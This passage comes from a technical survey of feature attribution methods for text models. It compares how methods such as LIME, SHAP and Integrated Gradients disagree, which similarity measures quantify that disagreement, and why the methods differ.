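| Saliency, Semantic Scope | gradients | one backward pass | 4 | 1 |
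| Gradient times input | gradients | one backward pass | −4 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weights | internal values | one run | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| LRP | internal values | about one backward pass | −2.5 | 0.5 or −0.5 |

ContextCite and ReAGent need the probability of the original answer after the input has changed, even though the model might now generate a different answer. An interface that reports probabilities only for the text it has just generated, or only for the few most likely tokens, may not provide this. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) remark in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that the full probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

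Their own method also needs only probabilities, and it avoids both deletion and masking. It compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one token of the prompt is unknown:

$$a_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The method computes the lower probability by averaging over every token that could stand in that place, weighting each by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. This defines precisely what it means for a token to be absent, but an exact calculation has one term for every token in the vocabulary.

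When only the output text is available, the analyst has to turn each answer into a number. MExGen does this by measuring how similar the new answer is to the original one. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born. It first answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, it replies that the context doesn't contain the answer, which gets a similarity of 0.01. If only the words "and raised" are missing, it replies that she was born in Houston, which gets 0.4. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values can all use such a similarity as the target score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some similarity measures led to attributions close to those from log-probabilities. However, the attributions depend on the measure, and one that gives little weight to a changed number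 or a missing "not" will give low scores to the words responsible for that change.

Sampling adds a further difficulty, since a model that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which collects many answers to the original prompt and many more after replacing one token with a close neighbour in meaning. It then tests whether answers differ more between the two groups than within them. In a request for legal advice, a high score for the name of the accused would be a warning sign. The method needs a new set of answers for every replacement of every token. It explains the model's range of possible answers, so it can't show why the model gave a particular answer.

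## Measuring how far attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods give scores in different units. For example, ReAGent gives each feature a share of 1, while saliency gives the length of a gradient. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought the scores from different methods were not directly comparable. To compare explanations, 21 instead looked at which features ranked highest, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen checked whether each top feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 checked the order of the top features. Sixteen looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

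### Similarity measures

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top $k$ features of each attribution, $T_k(A)$, meaning the $k$ features with the largest scores regardless of sign. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two attributions have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions.

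The remaining two measures cover all features, or any set that the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs that both attributions put in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature $i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Many studies of text models use Kendall's rank correlation instead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

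$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both correlations range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the pairwise rank agreement, minus one, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list without a fixed cut-off. It takes the feature agreement at every depth $d$ and averages these values with weights that shrink by a factor $p$, between 0 and 1, at each step:

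$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|T_d(A) \cap T_d(B)|}{d}$$

A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this measure, along with Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, to compare methods that score training documents instead of parts of the input. It also tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, since two methods might be related even if their rankings differ.

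Suppose one method ranks five tokens in the order a, b, c, d, e, and another ranks them b, a, c, e, d. The first two tokens have changed places, and so have the last two. The measures give very different results:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.8 |
| Spearman | 0.8 |
| Kendall | 0.6 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.88 |
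| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.48 |

Four tokens have moved by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are not, so Kendall's $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. For rank-biased overlap, the lists count as identical from the fifth place on, because by then both contain all five tokens.

Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves. With $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ as the average scores,

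$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive constant does not change Pearson's correlation $r$, so $r$ can compare methods with different units as long as the scores are roughly proportional.

For methods that give signed scores, the analyst also has to decide whether to keep the signs. For "Great movie for a great nap!", the three words with the largest scores, ignoring sign, are both "great"s and "movie" in SHAP, and the second "great", "nap" and "movie" in LIME. The methods share two of the three words, so feature agreement is 2/3. But SHAP gives both shared words positive scores and LIME gives both negative ones, so sign agreement is 0. Over all seven tokens, Pearson's correlation is −0.83 with the signs and 0.42 without them.

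A value is also hard to interpret unless we know what chance would produce. On average, two random rankings of $n$ features share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ features, have a rank agreement of $1/n$, order half of all feature pairs the same way, and have a correlation of zero.

### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues used the six measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP, saliency, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. COMPAS is a table with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit is a table with 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. AG News is a collection of sentences from news articles, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs. For the methods that need many samples, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than is usually recommended,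 so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

The COMPAS experiment used a small neural network that predicted whether a defendant was at low or high risk of reoffending. Saliency agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed much less with each other. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit. Compared with logistic regression, a much simpler model, neural networks also showed similar or stronger disagreement.

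The higher feature agreement on COMPAS is hard to interpret because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The study's cut-off for non-trivial disagreement was 0.75, barely above that average.

For text, they used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words one at a time. It sorted the news sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions for 7,600 sentences and set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the average sentence length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.113. Gradient methods agreed more with each other. For example, saliency and gradient times input had a feature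 agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

Krishna and colleagues describe rank agreement below 0.1 as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which makes the results sound worse than they are. If two methods highlight the same 11 words, but one ranks the other's first word last and keeps the rest in order, every word changes position and rank agreement is 0. The rank agreement expected by chance is only about 0.02. They also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, scoring each shared feature $i$ as $1 - |r_A(i) - r_B(i)|/k$, where $r_A(i)$ is its rank in attribution $A$. On COMPAS, this version showed less disagreement than the strict one. The low rank correlations on news text are better evidence of disagreement because rank correlation doesn't require exact matches.

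The image results varied with what counted as a feature. When the features were whole regions of a photograph, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. When they were single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. These are different pairs of methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature size, but it suggests that a result for whole sentences may not hold for tokens.

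### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then gave 25 people pairs of explanations from different methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Each saw five pairs, all for the COMPAS network, and was told to assume that the network's prediction of high risk was correct.

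Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers selected these cases, so the figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree in general. The paper is also inconsistent about how they were selected. The researchers chose cases with high disagreement according to the main text, but an appendix states that they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

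When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input least often, in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, and choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful to the model.

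Of the 25 participants, 14 said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved these with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to run. Five had no clear way of resolving them, and only two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used rules of thumb or were uncertain, but that figure refers to 12 of these 14 people, not to all 25 participants.

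### Attention and transformers

The LSTM results do not show whether methods also disagree on transformers. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared explanations for DistilBERT, a small transformer, and for a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. Two of the five tasks were to classify the sentiment of a single text, and the other three were to judge how two texts were related, for example whether one sentence implied the other. The researchers trained each model three times and explained its predictions for 500 examples per task.

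Their methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP: GradientSHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. They also used attention rollout for DistilBERT and plain attention weights for the BiLSTM. The table gives the range of average Kendall correlations across the five tasks:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
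|---|---|---|
| Attention and any other method | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

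Attention correlated weakly with every other method on both models. On DistilBERT, all the other pairs of methods also correlated weakly, except the two pairs in which one method builds on the other. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are supposed to approximate the same Shapley values, yet their correlation on DistilBERT never exceeded 0.18. On the BiLSTM, the highest correlations were on the single-text tasks.

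These results undermine the argument that attention must be a poor explanation because it correlates weakly with established methods. On a transformer, most of the established methods would fail the same test. Neely and colleagues also object that rank correlation can be low for explanations that look alike. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01 because they ranked the other words differently.

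In their 2022 paper, Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. They had drawn the same conclusion about attribution methods in general in 2021, and the broader conclusion seems right, since none of their objections is specific to attention. Their 2022 paper suggests checking instead whether explanations match human intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. This is less convincing, because a match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible.

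### Rank correlation or Pearson's correlation

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue that much of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods comes from measuring it with rank correlation. In most sentences only a few words matter, and the rest get scores near zero. The order of the low-scoring words is largely noise, but rank correlation gives it as much weight as the order of the important ones.

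Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores of 0.01 to 0.06, rising from left to right. A second method gives "great" 0.80 and the other six words the same small scores in reverse order. Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because both methods score "great" far above the other words, which are all near zero. Kendall's is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 pairs of words are in opposite orders.

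Jukić and colleagues also measured both correlations on four classification tasks, using the same two types of model as Neely and colleagues and the same methods except LIME and attention. For DistilBERT, the average correlation over all pairs of methods was 0.15 to 0.18 with Kendall and 0.28 to 0.36 with Pearson. They interpret the higher Pearson values as a sign that Kendall was penalizing trivial differences.

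However, Pearson's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's even when there are no near-zero scores to cause trouble. For two sets of normally distributed scores, the relation is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

so Pearson values of 0.28 to 0.36 would correspond to Kendall values of 0.18 to 0.23. The measured values were only slightly lower. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that most of the gap is a difference of scale. Neely and colleagues report that they also tried Pearson and got similar results. A Pearson correlation of about 0.3 is still weak, so changing the measure doesn't remove the disagreement on transformers.

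Pearson's correlation can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose both methods give "great" a score of 1, but one gives "old" 0.3 and the other gives "Japanese" 0.3, with zero for all other words. The two methods give opposite answers about whether a film's nationality affects the model's output, yet their correlation is 0.89 because the shared score for "great" dominates it. Pearson works well for checking whether two methods give most of the weight to the same words, but top-$k$ measures are more informative about the second or third most important word.

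This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the methods are meant to measure. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its input tokens, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt this, and the example of "not good" supports them. Occlusion and Shapley values give "good" opposite signs there because they measure different quantities. Jukić and colleagues' argument works only for methods meant to measure the same quantity, and they acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

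### How many tokens to compare

Top-$k$ measures avoid the noise among unimportant words, but they require choosing $k$. A fixed $k$ can separate two words with nearly equal scores, or include words with hardly any weight. It also affects short and long sentences differently, because any two methods agree perfectly once $k$ equals the number of tokens.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the scores to set $k$ separately for each sentence and method. They select the tokens whose scores are peaks, and $k$ is the number of peaks. A score is a peak if it is higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens and the sentence average. In the film review, the gradient scores average 0.12 and peak at "movie" (0.17) and "nap" (0.23), so $k$ is 2. The second "great" scores 0.14, which is above average,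 but it isn't a peak because its neighbour "nap" scores higher. The rule is meant to pick one word from each important phrase.

Kamp and colleagues define agreement@k to compare any number of methods at once. The relevance of a token is the share of methods that select it, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects. If one method selects tokens a, b, c and d, and another selects a, b, c and e, then a, b and c each have a relevance of 1, while d and e each have 0.5, so agreement@k is 0.8. Two methods that select entirely different tokens still get 0.5, the lowest possible score for two methods.

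They tested six versions of LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on DistilBERT, which had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair of sentences had an average of 21 tokens. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators marked about 4 as important.

The gains in agreement were small. For gradient times input, the rule raised the score by 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1 and by 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4, but did not raise it over a fixed $k$ above 5. For Integrated Gradients, the largest gain was 0.04. Some of this improvement may come from selecting more tokens, since agreement for these methods also rose when the researchers increased the fixed $k$. The rule is more useful for deciding how many words to highlight when there are no human annotations to base the number on. Kamp and colleagues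 tested it on only one model and one task.

### Which methods and inputs agree most

Studies differ on which methods agree with each other. Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between SHAP and LIME, and the lowest in pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. Krishna and colleagues found better agreement among gradient methods on news text. In the same study, saliency and gradient times input disagreed on COMPAS but were among the more similar pairs on news. Only methods with closely related calculations, such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, agreed fairly consistently. A developer therefore can't assume that two methods that agree on one model will agree on another.

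*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on a transformer with about 400 million parameters that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. It measured the overlap between two methods' top-20 token lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average for each category was between 0.17 and 0.34, or roughly 6 to 10 shared tokens out of 20. The lowest value for any pair of methods was 0.036, for LIME and occlusion.

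Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods of the same family agree best. Their averages barely support this. Agreement averaged 0.31 between SHAP and LIME and 0.30 between two gradient-based methods, but it was also 0.29 between occlusion and gradient times input, which are from different families. They also conclude that agreement rises with the model's accuracy, because agreement was lowest for a vague "general" category in which the model recognized only 6% of abstracts. But each category's figure comes from a single abstract, so the differences between categories could be due to the particular texts.

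Jukić and colleagues found nearly the opposite on whole test sets, which are much stronger evidence than five abstracts. The methods agreed less on easy examples, which the model classified correctly after each of five rounds of training, than on ambiguous ones, which it classified correctly after two or three. The average Pearson correlation was 0.24 to 0.34 for the easy examples and 0.36 to 0.50 for the ambiguous ones. A confident, correct prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the methods will agree on its explanation.

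### Models that generate text

All these models are classifiers. Few studies measure agreement between methods on decoder-only models, the type that generates text, and some of the recent comparisons are only qualitative. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from several methods for two sentences, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and judges the lists by how high they rank the words that should matter. Two sentences are too few to estimate how often methods disagree. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP by inspection, but it uses DistilBERT, a small encoder model. The strong disagreement that Huang and colleagues found between word scores for ChatGPT is more direct evidence, though it covers only sentiment verdicts and a crude target score.

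Nguyen compared different settings of one method, Integrated Gradients, on a generative model. He used it to rank the prompt tokens for answers of up to 16 tokens that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 120 factual questions. Attributing the logit and attributing the log-probability of the same output token gave rankings with a Spearman correlation of only 0.57. The correlation was 0.47 between the rankings for the probability and the log-probability, which shared fewer than half of their top five tokens on average. Comparing two methods with different target scores could therefore produce a low correlation even if the methods would agree when given the same score.

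## Why attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree because they are designed to answer different questions about an output, because they use different mathematical definitions for the same question, or because at least one of them is wrong. Only an error justifies discarding an explanation, but conflicting heat maps alone don't show whether either map is wrong.

### Different questions about the same output

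Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

- the score to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive credit

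Holding a token fixed means leaving it in the model's input unchanged but giving it no attribution.

For example, a model receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." If an analyst asks which of all the earlier tokens made "noir" likely, Integrated Gradients assigns most of the attribution to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself. If the analyst instead holds those three words fixed and asks which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", most of the attribution goes to "black".

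This second version still omits the prompt's influence on the words "Le chien est", which the model also wrote. The analyst can include that influence by explaining the log-probability of the whole answer.

Nguyen warns against what he calls the self-attribution fallacy, which is to treat credit for the model's own earlier words as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a model adds a false statement to a summary, and an attribution gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. A passage in the source document may still explain the false statement, because the attribution shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one. A developer who concludes that the document played no part could change how the model generates text when the cause was in the document.

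In Nguyen's experiment with 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question received 25%, and the system prompt received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the beginning of the text. Models often direct a lot of attention to this token even though it has no content.

Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56% of their top five tokens on average. The prompt scores changed because Integrated Gradients started from a baseline that contained the generated tokens, so it measured gradients at different points.

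Nguyen's rankings also changed with the choice between logit, probability and log-probability, because these three scores have different gradients. For output token $w$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x_i} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_w}{\partial x_i} = p_w\,\frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial x_i}$$

A prompt token that raises every logit equally gets credit if the analyst explains the logit, but none if the analyst explains the log-probability. In the second equation, the gradients of the probability and log-probability differ only by the factor $p_w$, so gradient times input, which uses a single point, ranks prompt tokens the same way for both. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because it averages over a path along which $p_w$ changes, and explaining the probability gives more weight to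 the points where the output token was already likely.

Whether a method works as intended can also depend on what the analyst holds fixed. Nguyen used a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many small networks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router can switch experts and make the output jump. Gradients don't capture such jumps. If the output stayed at 0 for half the path, then jumped to 1 and stayed there, the gradient would be zero on both sides of the jump, so the attributions would add up to 0 instead of 1.

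For 60 of the questions, Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at every step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts that the router had chosen for the real input, the gap was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Keeping the experts fixed clearly reduced the gap, but the attributions then describe a model that can't switch experts.

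Nguyen also tested a masked-diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Its filling order stayed fixed, and the gap mostly shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048 steps. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generation process.

Nguyen's ranking results are harder to interpret because they come from the same mixture-of-experts model that showed the large gaps. Some of the reordering may be due to numerical error rather than the changed question. All the experiments also use one attribution method and short answers. Still, the equations show that different target scores would produce different attributions even without numerical error.

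The contract also helps compare methods. ContextCite explains a whole answer and credits only the context, so there is no reason to expect its scores to match those of a method that explains the next token and credits everything before it. Which question to ask depends on what the analyst wants to know, since the contract doesn't specify it.

### Different mathematics for the same question

Methods can disagree even if they explain the same score and credit the same tokens. Sarpong and Commey organize the remaining differences around five choices:

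| Choice | What it settles | Examples of methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a part to be absent | SHAP |
| Baseline | what to compare the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | how to get from the baseline to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | how to pass credit back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

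How a method defines a word's absence matters most when words tend to occur together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Hong" and 0 otherwise, ignoring "Kong". The two words always appear together, and half of all texts contain them. To compute Shapley values for a text that contains both, the analyst needs the classifier's output when only "Kong" is present.

One option is to replace "Hong" with a word from a random text, whether or not that text contains "Kong". The average output is then 0.5, the same as when neither word is known, so "Hong" gets 0.5 and "Kong" gets 0. The other is to average only over texts that contain "Kong". These all also contain "Hong", so the output is 1 and each word gets 0.25. The first calculation shows which words the classifier uses, and the second shows how informative each word is about the output.

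Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about these options. Some recommend the first for almost every purpose, arguing that the second confuses association with causation. Others object that the first requires running the model on inputs that never occur, such as "Hong" without "Kong".

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline using the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes one half to each feature. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct for their baselines.

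The path can have the same effect while the baseline stays at $(0, 0)$. For any path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the path first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$. The slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is zero while $x_1$ is rising, so $x_1$ has an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ has an attribution of 1. Raising $x_2$ first swaps the two attributions. The attributions sum to 1 on every path, so completeness doesn't determine which path is right. The usual argument for the straight line is that it treats the two features alike.

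Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as versions of a single procedure. Each method approximates the model $f$ with a linear formula $g$ that fits as well as possible on altered versions of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input $x$, and $\ell$ is the error of the formula on the altered input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether the formula has to match the model's outputs or its slopes:

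| Method | Alteration | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | add tiny random numbers | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | add larger random numbers | slopes |
| LIME with continuous noise | add larger random numbers | outputs |
| Gradient times input | shrink the whole input very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | shrink the whole input by any factor down to zero | slopes |
| Occlusion | remove one part | outputs |
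| LIME | remove random parts, with more weight on copies close to the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | remove random parts, with the Shapley weights | outputs |

The framework doesn't cover every method. DeepLIFT, for example, falls outside it.

Methods that add noise to the input measure something different from methods that shrink or remove it, even on a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give 3 and 1, the model's coefficients. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give 3 and 10, the amounts that each feature adds to the output. The first group therefore ranks $x_1$ higher and the second ranks $x_2$ higher, although both results are correct.

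The plain gradient also depends on units. If $x_2$ is recorded in units ten times as large, its value becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 10, so the gradient ranks it first. The products stay at 3 and 10. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to study how such scaling and the encoding of inputs as numbers affect explanations.

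Han and colleagues found that attribution methods fell into two groups when explaining a small neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Methods within each group gave similar explanations. One group contained the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other contained LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping on COMPAS.

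Which methods did best depended on how the researchers tested them. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were better at identifying features that could be altered slightly without much effect on the prediction, while the other five were better at identifying those that could be set to zero. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d$.

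The theorem rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but it doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Its proof relies on an input on which the explanation does badly, and nobody may care about that input. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. For text, Han and colleagues' framework favours methods that remove words, since adding a small number to a word doesn't give another word. They add that none of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, so replacing a word with one of many alternatives would need a new method.

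Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. That seems too strong. On a linear model with a baseline of zero, occlusion, Shapley values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all give $w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. If they disagree by more than numerical error, the model can't be linear over the range they cover. For "not good", all of the difference between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values came from the interaction between the two words. A disagreement between methods with the same baseline can therefore be a sign that the features interact, or that the model's response to one of them is curved.

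### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some methods seem to favour particular kinds of tokens. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined the four highest-scoring tokens from each of six methods, again using DistilBERT to judge how two sentences were related. About 10% of the tokens that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input selected were punctuation marks, while SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected fewer punctuation marks.

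Nearly every sentence in the data ended with a full stop, so full stops could hardly help the model tell the labels apart. Kamp and colleagues suspect that some methods find the approximate location of an important word but not the word itself. Alternatively, the model may have used the full stops, for instance to find where one sentence ended and the next began.

Methods also selected different words within the same phrase. The researchers examined 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", in which several methods had selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. In about half of those cases, gradient times input selected the determiner. Both methods had found the same phrase, but a token-by-token comparison would often count this as a disagreement.

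Kamp and colleagues found an average agreement@k of 0.69 for phrases and 0.61 for tokens, where the lowest possible value for two methods is 0.5. They compare these figures with chance levels of 0.57 and 0.54, which suggests that methods agree more on phrases than on tokens, relative to chance. However, the chance levels assume four highlighted tokens, whereas the agreement figures come from the researchers' peak rule, which highlighted more than four on average.

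They also report a fairer comparison, in which they shuffled each method's scores before applying the same rule. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled scores was about 0.66 for phrases and 0.58 for tokens. Measured agreement was only about 0.03 higher in both cases. Agreement is higher for phrases mostly because there are fewer of them to choose from, so comparing tokens rather than phrases explains little of the disagreement.

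A difference in word preferences could come from the task, the model or the method. To separate these causes in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order.

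The researchers trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on every dataset. They then recorded which token got the highest score from each of six methods: SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with and without an extra multiplication by the input. If neither the model nor the method had a preference, the top token should be equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

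| Data | BERT, plain gradient | BERT, average of six methods | ModernBERT, plain gradient | ModernBERT, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six cases. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradients had less position bias there but favoured full stops over commas. A randomization test showed that these patterns were too strong to be sampling noise.

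Lexical bias, a preference for particular tokens, had an average strength of 0.04 to 0.19 on BERT and 0.06 to 0.29 on ModernBERT. ModernBERT therefore had more lexical bias than BERT but less position bias. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, though two models are too few to establish one.

They attribute the biases partly to the methods, because different methods gave different patterns on the same trained model. But random labels guarantee only that no token is useful for predicting the label. The trained network's output might still depend more on the first token than on the others. In that case, a faithful method would favour the first token rather than spread attribution evenly.

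The same problem affects their second experiment, which used real text. They trained the models to recognize causal sentences, using inputs of three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal. Each set of three appeared in all six orders. The models were almost always right, and the attributions for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially when the sentences were non-causal. This could be a bias of the methods, or BERT may have relied more on the last sentence.

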